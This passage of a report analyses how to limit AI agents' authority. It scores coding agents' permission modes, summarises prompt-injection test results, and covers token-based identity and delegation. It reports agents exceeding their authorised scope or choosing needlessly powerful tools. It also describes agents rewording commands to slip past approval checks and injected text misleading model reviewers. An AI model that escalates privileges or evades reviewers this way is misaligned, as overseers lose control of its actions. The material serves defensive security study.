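| B | the handler | 1 | 1 | 1 | no reviewer |
| C | the handler and the reviewer together | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Moving from A to B lets the bank do something new. Moving from B to C doesn't let the bank do anything more, but the handler can no longer do that new thing alone.

If the bank instead gave a second handler direct access in version B, either handler could pay without the other, so both would score 1 and Authority Separation would stay at 1. Chen and colleagues call this replication. The scores need not add up to 1 because Principal Authority measures what each participant can do.

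### Thirteen configurations of three coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied the method to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. Their list, Agent-599, has 599 outcomes in 46 categories. The outcomes include reading the secret in a project's settings file, deleting a file outside the project, and replacing a credential. A replacement counts as complete only when the new credential works and the old one doesn't.

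They read the source code of a fixed version of each product and ran the operations in controlled environments with synthetic data and credentials. When an action needed approval, they gave it themselves and also checked whether the action could succeed without it. This produced 7,787 results across 13 configurations.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Need one participant | Need two | Need three | Authority Separation |
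|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask and Codex Auto | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build and OpenCode Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Default with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 |
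| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan with Model Review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 |

In Codex's Ask mode, the main assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 together with the user, who has to approve them. Its Principal Authority is therefore

(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764.

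The user contributes only to the 279 outcomes that need approval and scores (279/2) / 599 = 0.233. Auto mode produces the same totals, but a second language model, called the Guardian, gives the approval.

Full Access adds only two outcomes to what Codex can do, raising the total from 597 to 599. It has a larger effect on what the assistant can do alone, which rises from 53% of the list to 100%.

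The reason is how Codex combines a sandbox with approvals. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces a sandbox that typically confines the agent to its current workspace, and network access is off by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that the model-based reviewer doesn't check routine actions the sandbox already allows. The assistant can therefore do a good deal without approval and most of the rest with it. Full Access removes the filesystem and network boundaries, so the assistant no longer has to ask for approval.

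The two additional outcomes are changing a password and activating a user group, both inside a session that is already running. An approval lets Codex start a new process with fewer restrictions, but it can't lift the restrictions on a process that is already running.

The number of outcomes the assistant can achieve alone is probably the most useful column in the table for someone worried about manipulation. An attacker who misleads only the assistant can achieve 318 outcomes in Ask mode and 599 in Full Access. A comparison of the total outcomes possible in each mode would show almost none of this difference.

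### Closing one route among several

OpenCode and Gemini CLI each have a mode called Plan, in which the agent is supposed to work out what to do before changing anything. In OpenCode, the agent can bring about the same 537 outcomes in Plan as in the ordinary Build mode, each with a single participant. In Gemini CLI, Plan reduces the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the built-in tool for editing ordinary files but leaves the agent a shell, which can run commands. The agent can still edit those files through the shell or hand the edit to another agent that can make it. OpenCode doesn't sandbox the shell, so nothing at a lower level blocks the edit. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, leaving a small set of built-in tools, mostly for reading and searching.

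One shell can replace hundreds of tools because it gives access to file utilities, databases, and any client program that someone has already logged in to. A reviewer who judges an agent's authority by the number or names of its tools could therefore be badly wrong. The support agent has no shell, so its three tools are a fairly accurate guide to what it can do directly.

Approval rules have the same weakness if they recognise only certain requests. Chen and colleagues found that an agent could sometimes avoid a check on a command's text by expressing the same operation differently. In Codex, the sandbox still blocked deletions outside the workspace, so the agent needed approval for them. OpenCode had no such boundary behind the check, so the agent could make those deletions without approval. They reported the findings privately to both developers on 25 September 2026 and don't claim that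 either has confirmed them.

Unlike a closed route, Gemini's Model Review puts a second language model, Conseca, on almost every path to an outcome, so the agent can't avoid it by switching tools. The number of possible outcomes stays the same, but nearly all of them need one more participant. Only 11 finish before the review.

Additional agents don't have this effect by themselves. A helper that Codex starts gets the same permissions as the main assistant and the same score. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant for looking around a codebase, but it can bring about all 537 outcomes alone because it also has a shell. Gemini's equivalent, Investigator, can only read and search, and it scores 0.115. If a helper reads text from outsiders, its own score measures what they can gain by misleading it, however narrow its job title.

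### Possible, likely and harmful

These counts measure what a system could do, not how often an attack would succeed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines measures that reflect how often attacks succeed. They include the unsafe action rate, which is the share of test scenarios in which an agent breaks its policy, and the expected monetary loss over a fixed period against a particular kind of attacker. Two support agents with the same permissions would have identical AuthorityLens scores, but their unsafe action rates would differ greatly if one obeyed one malicious ticket in ten and the other obeyed one in a thousand.

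This is a reasonable way to measure retained authority, which assumes that the manipulation has already worked. A bigger problem is that Agent-599 doesn't measure harm. It gives every outcome equal weight, so each of its 28 text operations, such as reversing the order of the lines in a file, counts as much as reading a secret credential. The rise from 53% to 100% in Codex may therefore understate the increase in danger, since the outcomes that needed approval were largely those beyond the sandbox.

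Chen and colleagues call equal weighting a convention for comparison and note that users can substitute their own weights. *Bounded Agents* (2026) instead gives each resource a weight between 0 and 1 and the agent a budget that shrinks as it acts. The agent can use a resource only if the resource's weight is no more than the remaining budget. If the shop gave each customer record a weight of 0.05 and the agent a budget of 1 per ticket, the agent could open at most twenty records per ticket. Someone still has to choose the weights, which takes judgement.

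The score also omits amounts unless the list includes them. An agent that can pay a $200 refund gets the same score for "pay a refund that the shop does not owe" as one that can pay $20,000. The worst-case sums for the support agent include the amounts but not who would have to cooperate, so it seems sensible to use both methods.

Another gap concerns influence. Suppose the shop applies AuthorityLens to its support agent and to a colleague in accounts whose login can only change customers' email addresses. The list has four outcomes: sending a customer's record to a stranger, paying a refund the shop doesn't owe, changing the address on an account, and deleting a record. By itself, the agent can cause the first two. The colleague can cause the third, and neither can cause the fourth. So System Authority is 3/4, and the agent's Principal Authority is 2/4.

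The change of address doesn't count toward the agent's score, because the colleague could make it without the agent. Chen and colleagues define authority more narrowly than Miller and Shapiro do, as power that a system grants. The score can therefore understate what an attacker might achieve through other people.

If a test environment already contains a logged-in client for some service, the paper treats the login as part of the test conditions and doesn't count the person who set it up as a participant. This suits the study of manipulation, since an attacker can use the login without involving that person again. But the researchers gave every product the same prepared environment, so their results compare products and can't show what Codex could reach on a particular company's laptops, which depends on the credentials stored there.

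The audit may also have missed routes. Finding another route could increase the number of groups able to act but never reduce it, so the published System Authority is a minimum and the number of required participants is a maximum. In Codex's Ask mode, for example, the assistant may be able to produce more than 318 outcomes unassisted. However, the researchers searched for these routes deliberately, while a misled agent would have to find them or get them from its attacker.

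### When the same text misleads the reviewer

Codex's Ask and Auto modes both have an Authority Separation of 1.467, although a person approves actions in one and a language model in the other. Chen and colleagues count each reviewer as a separate principal "regardless of its independence or diligence". Because they supplied the approvals themselves, their results show that an action needs a reviewer's consent, but not whether the reviewer would refuse an action that an attacker had prompted.

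This matters most when the reviewer is also a model. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex sends the reviewer the planned action together with recent context. If that context includes the attacker's text, the text may mislead both models. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog defends the arrangement on the grounds that the reviewer is a separate agent that considers the user's intent, the security policy, and the likely impact. But NVIDIA's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, reports that attackers routinely subvert language models used as judges.

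The published counts allow a rough correction. An attacker who misleads the assistant in Auto mode can cause 318 outcomes, or 597 if the Guardian is misled too, which is almost as many as in Full Access. The range is wider in Gemini's Yolo mode with Model Review, from 11 outcomes if only the assistant is misled to 545 if Conseca is too. In Gemini's Default mode with Model Review, misleading both models yields only 79 outcomes, because the other 473 also need the user's approval. That protection is weaker than it looks if, as Chen and colleagues note, people accept most permission prompts.

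The Guardian can also act without the assistant. Its settings describe it as read-only, but this restricts little besides changes to files. Chen and colleagues found 134 outcomes that it could bring about alone. Most were reads, but it could also change the state of a running shell and undo uncommitted changes through a database connection that was already open. The assistant could already bring about all 134 by itself, so they add nothing to the system's total, but an attacker who misleads only the Guardian could use them.

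## Relying on the model to resist manipulation

The scores for the three coding agents are based on the assumption that an attacker has already misled the model. If that almost never happened, the shop could reasonably leave its agent's permissions broad and trust the model to use them well. On this view, the model's own judgment should limit the agent's authority. Three other views hold that the limit should come from the agent's credentials, the task, or a second decision-maker.

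### The case for broad permissions

Suppose the shop lets its agent send email only to the address that opened the ticket. The rule stops the agent from mailing the customer database to a stranger, but it also stops it from sending a receipt to a customer's employer, which customers often need. The shop could add exceptions for receipts and gifts, but the rule would still block other reasonable requests. A model that understands the ticket could tell a receipt from a database without a list of exceptions.

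Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of this argument in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. They wrote the paper for Perplexity, which runs agents for millions of users, in response to questions from the US government. They write that many existing controls fit agents badly because engineers designed those controls for software with a narrow, predictable job.

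They favour several layers of defence over trusting the model alone, but their description of desktop computers suggests an argument for trusting it. Operating systems give human users enough access to do serious damage, and organisations have tolerated this because most users act in good faith, the prospect of punishment deters many of the rest, and people work slowly. A model that reliably acted in good faith would meet only the first of these conditions, because the threat of losing a job doesn't deter a language model and agents work much faster than people.

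The laboratories present trustworthy models as a goal they are approaching. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with its model Claude Opus 4.5, says the company is aiming for agents that handle high-value tasks "without significant prompt injection risk", but calls prompt injection "far from a solved problem". Boris Cherny of Anthropic makes the most optimistic statement, about the later Claude Opus 5, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*. He says the success rate of injection attacks drops to "~0" when Anthropic combines the trained model with detectors for injected text and with Auto Mode, a setting of its coding agent. Because his claim covers the whole product, the shop would get only part of that protection by choosing the same model.

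### How training and classifiers work

Developers train a model to resist prompt injection by giving it many examples in which a document or tool result contains a planted instruction, and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. The model may learn to resist only the kinds of attack in the examples. Developers can reduce this problem by generating new attacks against the current version of the model while it trains.

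OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company uses to find weaknesses in its models before a wider release. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. OpenAI says it built the attacker because its existing ways of attacking its own models don't scale.

An input classifier is a separate model, usually a small one, that reads incoming text and labels it safe or unsafe. The harness can withhold unsafe text from the main model. This requires no change to the main model, but someone has to choose how strict the classifier should be. A customer who writes "ignore my last email and refund the other order instead" is making an ordinary request, but it looks a lot like an injection. A stricter classifier will let fewer attacks through but block more tickets like this one.

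In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, adding improved safeguards lowered the attack success rate more than choosing Opus 4.5 over the smaller Sonnet 4.5 did. The attacker adapted to the defence and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reports that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 13.8% to 1.9%.

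### Test results in 2026

Models have become much better at resisting manipulation since 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest that year in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 models. When the organisers replayed a selection of the attacks, most models broke their rules in nearly every test situation within ten tries.

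Anthropic now uses a harder test of resistance to prompt injection, which it developed with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute, and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them. The test has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, and it replaced an older test that Claude models had almost stopped failing. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from July, in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8.

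The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% within 15 attempts. OpenAI had written in the same month that its latest models already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Both can be true, because a model can do almost perfectly on old attacks and still fail on newer ones.

OpenAI reported in October that its GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. That is about one failure in 35, but OpenAI used its own test, so the number isn't comparable with those above. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests with model reports up to November 2026, shows wide differences between models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's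 *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as 64.7%. A shop that relied on its model's resistance and then switched to a cheaper model could lose most of its protection without changing any permissions.

Results for one model also vary with the test. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack tool succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment without safeguards and 2.09% with them. In a browser, the figure without safeguards was 31%. The model's rate on the fixed set of attacks was 0.5%.

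Anthropic reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is an improvement, but if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the result would still be compatible with a successful attack in up to about 2.3% of those situations. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

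### A public competition

Independent attackers competing for money test a model's resistance better than a fixed list of attacks does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest that Gray Swan ran with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several laboratories. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

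Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails, and let the participant fill in one piece of outside text. An attack generally counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply. Attacks succeeded most often in scenarios with tool-using agents like the shop's, at 4.8% across all models, compared with 2.5% for coding agents.

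The published rates count only attempts in which the agent both took the harmful action and hid it. They therefore understate the risk to the shop, which loses the money from a refund whether or not the agent mentions it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. The more robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the action in 1% to 3% of attempts.

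In other respects the contest favoured the attackers. They could read the agent's whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to make it take, whereas someone writing to the shop would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. A real attacker can read the agent's answer and write again, which the contest did not allow.

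The models in this contest are older than those in the autumn results. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its contest for agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes.

### When the attacker adapts to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere designed attacks for each of 12 published defences. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

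| Type of defence | Original or fixed test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that stress the user's task | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks (Meta SecAlign) | 2% | 96% |
| Input classifiers (four tested) | not given here | above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |

They also held a contest with more than 500 participants. The human attackers together succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

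The shop can't use these rates to estimate how likely an attack on its agent is to work. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether a determined attacker could break each defence at all, so they allowed themselves a great deal of computing power. Their attack on the classifiers also received the confidence score after each try, which nobody sending tickets to the shop would see. They still consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

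The results of Nasr and colleagues undermine any claim of safety based on a fixed list of attacks, including a score of 0.2% on a benchmark whose attacks were written before the model came out. But they do not refute the newer system cards. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks generalises poorly, and that in earlier research on image models, only training with attacks optimised during the process gave meaningful robustness. OpenAI's self-play appears to be training of that kind, but they did not test it because OpenAI published it nine months after their study. They did bypass Data Sentinel, a detector trained to recognise adaptive attacks.

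### A low rate over many attempts

An attacker whose first ticket fails can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose that p is 0.1%, the single-attempt rate that *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives for that model on the older benchmark. For 1,000 tickets,

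1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the shop would need a model that fails on at most about one attempt in 20,000.

The last column of this table shows what the single-attempt rates would imply for repeated attempts if the attempts were independent. Published results suggest that this assumption exaggerates the effect of repetition.

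| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and are based on an older benchmark than the other two. The gap probably exists because some situations are much harder to attack than others. If a model is practically immune in half the scenarios, more attempts help the attacker only in the other half. The attack success rate for Mythos Preview reportedly stayed near zero even after 100 attempts, though it would be 9.5% if the attempts were independent. So someone who sends the shop 1,000 similar tickets may have a much lower chance of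 success than 63%.

Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. People learn from their failures, and in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, successes against several models came faster once participants had apparently found an approach that worked. When the organisers reran attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models, they worked at least half the time. A first success can therefore help an attacker far more than you would expect from the average success rate, because the attacker can reuse it.

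Attacks also carry over between models. The 44 selected attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models. An attacker may therefore be able to practise on another model and send the shop only a few tickets. Counting suspicious tickets would give little warning, and the agent may not give any warning either. In *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark in which 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, no model explicitly refused more than 1.0% of the time.

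Under the same assumption, better resistance that reduced the rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would lower the 63% to about 10%. But it wouldn't reduce the size of a loss, because an agent manipulated by a single ticket could still pay out $100,000 an hour. The shop therefore also needs limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of the laboratories that build these models, similarly call for defences in the system around the model.

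### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

A model with broad permissions must also use them sparingly when nobody is attacking it. Suppose the shop gives its agent a second way to look up orders, a tool that exports the whole customer table. A careful agent would almost never use it, because the ordinary look-up is enough for nearly every ticket.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this kind of choice in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Two language models and human reviewers confirmed beforehand that any of the six could do the task. The researchers sometimes made lower-privilege tools fail with temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. They counted how often an agent used a higher-privilege tool within five turns while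 a lower-privilege alternative remained untried.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Temporary faults strongly affected even careful models. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent at the shop might behave well for months, then start exporting the customer table on the day the ordinary look-up is down.

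General safety training did not stop models from using unnecessarily powerful tools. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. On a separate test of harmful behaviour, one model's score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model improved on both measures, though its use of these tools fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. This may be because exporting a table to answer an ordinary question doesn't look like a harmful request.

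Written instructions to prefer the least powerful tool, and to retry before moving to a stronger one, reduced the rate. They helped less once lower-privilege tools began to fail, which is when the agent most needed them.

Training aimed at the problem worked better. It first showed models examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded completing the task with lower-privilege tools and penalised premature escalation, most heavily when the agent had tried nothing else. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B took unnecessary power fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a smaller Qwen model that reasons before acting reached 18.9%. The trained models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use. But an agent that takes unnecessary power in more than a quarter of scenarios is hardly safe to trust with broad permissions, and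 the best models without this training already did better than that.

The scenarios were simulations in which a weaker tool was always enough. In real work, an agent may have good reason to think it isn't, so the rates describe a tendency and can't predict how often the shop's agent would overreach. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in Anthropic's 2026 tests also exceeded or tried to exceed their authorised scope with no attacker present, so limits on authority matter even when no one is manipulating the agent.

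## Giving the agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

Identity specialists would put the limit in the agent's credentials, where a misled model can't change it. They would make the agent a separate principal, with authority granted in its own name, so that logs can distinguish its actions from its users'. Its credentials should be narrow and expire soon. If the shop's agent held a token for one refund on one order, no ticket could get it to issue 500 refunds with that token.

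### A separate identity for the agent

Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a written purpose and a named owner who approves its access and handles incidents. The agent keeps the same identity for as long as it exists, but its permissions change. It normally has a minimal role, gets more permissions when a workflow needs them, and loses them when the workflow ends. Administrators then don't have to create an account for every ticket, and the agent appears under the same identity throughout a year of logs.

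The OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains widely used login standards, published a whitepaper on agent identity. According to Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025), one of the foundation's main concerns is that current systems can't distinguish a user's own action from one an agent takes in the user's name. To fix this, the foundation proposes giving the agent its own "on behalf of" credential, which proves that it may act for that user. SecurityInformed (2025) reports that the foundation also asks companies to manage each agent's identity from creation to removal, as they do for staff.

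Michael Scott, security chief at the data-security company Immuta, would trust agents less than the people they serve. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he argues that an agent shouldn't inherit all of its user's access, because it may do a task in ways that nobody anticipated when they granted the permissions.

The most detailed technical proposal is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which six engineers at companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. It treats an agent as a workload, a running program that has to prove its identity to other programs. Cloud companies have identified workloads for years, so the proposal mostly combines existing standards. IDPro's *Assembly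 Required*, an account by people involved in the draft, argues that the necessary standards already exist but still need to be put together.

Otsuka and colleagues disagree, because they think an agent has no stable body or behaviour to attach an identity to and so needs identity infrastructure designed from first principles. That may be true of agents that move between companies, but the argument for reusing existing infrastructure seems stronger for the support agent, because the shop knows exactly which program it is running and mainly needs to limit what that program can request.

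### One refund from start to finish

Suppose the shop adopts this approach, and a customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken.

Before any ticket arrives, the harness needs a runtime identity. When it starts, a provisioning service checks what software is running and where, then issues a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key. Thousands of copies of the same agent can run at once, and this credential identifies each one but doesn't authorize it to issue any refunds.

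When the ticket arrives, the ticket system creates a task, and a token service issues a task token. OpenAI describes this token as tied to the running agent and to the user or system that started the work. The token can also reflect the permitted purpose. In the shop's case, the ticket system started the work. The customer can't delegate authority over the shop's payments because they have none.

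The model reads the ticket and writes a refund call. The harness then presents the task token to an authorization server and requests a token for the refund tool. This step can use OAuth token exchange, a standard way of trading one token for another. The server applies the shop's policy and returns a token limited to one service and one action. The returned token might contain the following fields.

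| Field | Example | What the service can check |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | the shop's authorization server | whether a server it trusts issued the token |
| client_id | support-agent | which agent is acting |
| sub (subject) | ticket-system | on whose behalf the agent acts |
| aud (audience) | refund-tool | whether the token is meant for this service |
| scope | refund.create | what kind of operation it allows |
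| authorization_details | order 7311, at most $60, ticket 20418 | which transaction it covers |
| iat and exp | issued 10:00, expires 10:05 | whether it is still valid |
| jti (token number) | a unique value | whether it has seen the token before |

Kasselman and colleagues use `client_id` to identify the agent and `sub` to identify the user or system it acts for, and they require services to consider both. The field with the order number comes from Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension for single transactions. Without that field, the token would allow refunds on any order during its five-minute lifetime.

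The refund tool checks the token's issuer signature, audience and expiry time, then compares the request with the order and amount the token specifies, so it rejects a $200 refund or a refund on another order. The tool can then exchange the token for one that the payment company accepts. If the payment company accepts only the shop's static key, the refund tool is the last place that can enforce the $60 limit, because that key works for any refund up to the payment company's own caps. Microsoft therefore advises every downstream service to repeat the check on each call instead of trusting the software that called it.

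At 10:05 the token expires. Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, gives a sample with the same lifetime. It is a signed statement that a hypothetical "Support Triage Agent" trades for an access token, and its times of issue and expiry, written in seconds, differ by

1785271980 − 1785271680 = 300.

Carleton also forbids refresh tokens, which would let the agent renew its access without presenting a new statement. But his sample contains only general properties of the agent, such as the role "responder" and the group "support-eng", and each service decides what those properties allow. It doesn't specify a customer or order, because his proposal covers agents acting on their own behalf. A token like this can therefore cover every ticket in the shop, even if it expires in five minutes.

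Carleton, who works at Anthropic but does not present the draft as the company's position, also says that so many agents share one key because their creators usually have no right to set up credentials at the services the agents will use. Under his proposal, an administrator records once that a service should trust the platform that hosts the agents. The service then accepts each new agent when it first appears, without separate registration.

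### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

If the shop wrote its payment key into the agent's instructions, an attacker could submit a ticket asking the agent to repeat the key in an email. The attacker could then use the key from any computer, without the agent. To prevent this, Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to any credentials.

A credential broker is a service that stores long-lived secrets and gives the harness short-lived tokens when it needs them. The model writes "refund $60 on order 7311", the harness gets a token from the broker and attaches it to the request, and the model sees only the result. OpenAI recommends such services partly because they make access easier to review and revoke. The separation is weaker if the agent has a shell on the machine where the harness keeps its tokens, because the agent may be able to read them from a file.

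Tokens can still leak through logs or crash reports, so Kasselman and colleagues prefer credentials that work only together with a private key. The harness signs each request with the key, and the service checks the signature. Someone who steals the token but not the key can't use it. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" because they lack this protection, don't identify the agent, usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

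An attacker who controls the harness can still sign requests while that control lasts. Special hardware can make the key hard to copy, but it can't stop the compromised machine from using it.

The same applies inside a service, where one request may pass through several programs. Kasselman and colleagues give the example of an attacker who finds an access token in a log file and uses it for a transaction with a larger amount. They recommend replacing the access token on arrival with a transaction token, which fixes details such as the amount and won't work for a different transaction.

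### Passing work to another agent

Suppose the support agent hands refunds to a finance agent. If it passes on its own token, the finance agent can reach everything the support agent can. A separate, smaller grant would limit an attacker who misleads the finance agent to the refund.

The usual rule is that each step may narrow authority but never widen it. If a person P delegates to agent A, which delegates to agent B, then

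authority of B ⊆ authority of A ⊆ authority of P.

The first grant limits the authority of everyone in the delegation chain, however long the chain becomes. If one step could add authority, an attacker would only need to reach that step.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes keeping delegations in a central graph instead of writing them into tokens. An authorization engine consults the graph whenever an agent tries to act. It allows the action only if a chain of valid delegations connects the agent to a person who has the permission and the agent has an active session in a scope that covers the resource. A delegation can expire at a set time, apply only in a certain region, or limit how many times agents can pass it on.

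In one example, a developer named Alice delegates to an agent called Planner. Planner gives DocReader permission to read a design document and gives Copilot permission to change the code. The document contains an instruction to push the repository's contents to production. DocReader may try to follow it, but its delegation only covers reading, so the engine refuses any attempt to access the repository.

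The example offers less protection if Planner is manipulated. If DocReader includes the malicious instruction in its summary, Planner may conclude that the task calls for a push and delegate it to Copilot. Alice has the right to push code, so the chain is valid and the engine allows the push. Ibrahim and Li observe that reading the document can't cause a push unless repository access was delegated separately, but in their example an agent makes that delegation. Alice would be safer if her grant to Planner covered only documents.

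Ibrahim and Li prove that the engine allows an agent's action only if a person has the permission, a valid chain links that person to the agent, and a session is active in the right scope. So an agent can reach a resource only if someone behind it may reach it. They don't prove that each agent in the chain has less authority than the one before. That would require a rule for deciding which of two scopes is narrower, which they leave to whoever writes the policy. The protection also depends on every action going through the engine.

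Checking each action this way is fast enough to be practical. Ibrahim and Li modelled a file-sharing service and a workplace chat service, with and without agents. In the largest test, with about 786,000 relations, the median check took under 7 milliseconds. Some checks were much slower, and adding agents raised the mean check time to as much as 2.2 times what it was without them. The data were synthetic, but a few milliseconds would be small compared with the time a language model takes to answer.

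### What current frameworks and standards cover

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested how much of this protection developers get from existing software. They assumed that an attacker fully controls the model's output, and considered four threats: misuse of an agent's legitimate authority, reuse of a stolen token, an agent acquiring permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access. They derived eight requirements from these threats.

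They first built a simple runtime that gave every agent the same broad token and let the model decide what was allowed. All four attacks worked, as one would expect without a check outside the model. They then examined four widely used products. They tested LangGraph, a framework for building agents, by running its tool calls with a script in place of the model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the specification of the Model Context Protocol. The three frameworks met none of the requirements by default, and the protocol met some of them at least partly. None of the frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so this isn't a defect in the usual sense, but developers who don't add their own controls get none of the required protections.

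Dantuluri and Sundi also checked nine standards and technologies against the same list. This table shows which ones they rate as directly meeting each requirement.

| Requirement | Met directly by |
|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person's grant | OAuth token exchange, Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Only narrow authority when delegating | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Tie a credential to its holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
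| Issue short-lived credentials | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, OAuth token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Replace keys automatically | SPIFFE |
| Pass revocation on to every checking point | none |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | none |
| Enforce decisions outside the model | OAuth 2.1, Macaroons, Biscuit |

SPIFFE gives running programs an identity. The holder of a Macaroon or Biscuit token can add restrictions to it, but nobody can remove them. Mutual TLS and DPoP tie a token to a key, and OpenID Connect handles logins.

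No single entry covers the whole list, and the ratings are partly a matter of judgement. Dantuluri and Sundi rate the Model Context Protocol's key replacement, revocation and logging differently in two of their tables. They also leave out the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, which Kasselman and colleagues recommend for letting services notify each other that access has ended. The gap in revocation is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

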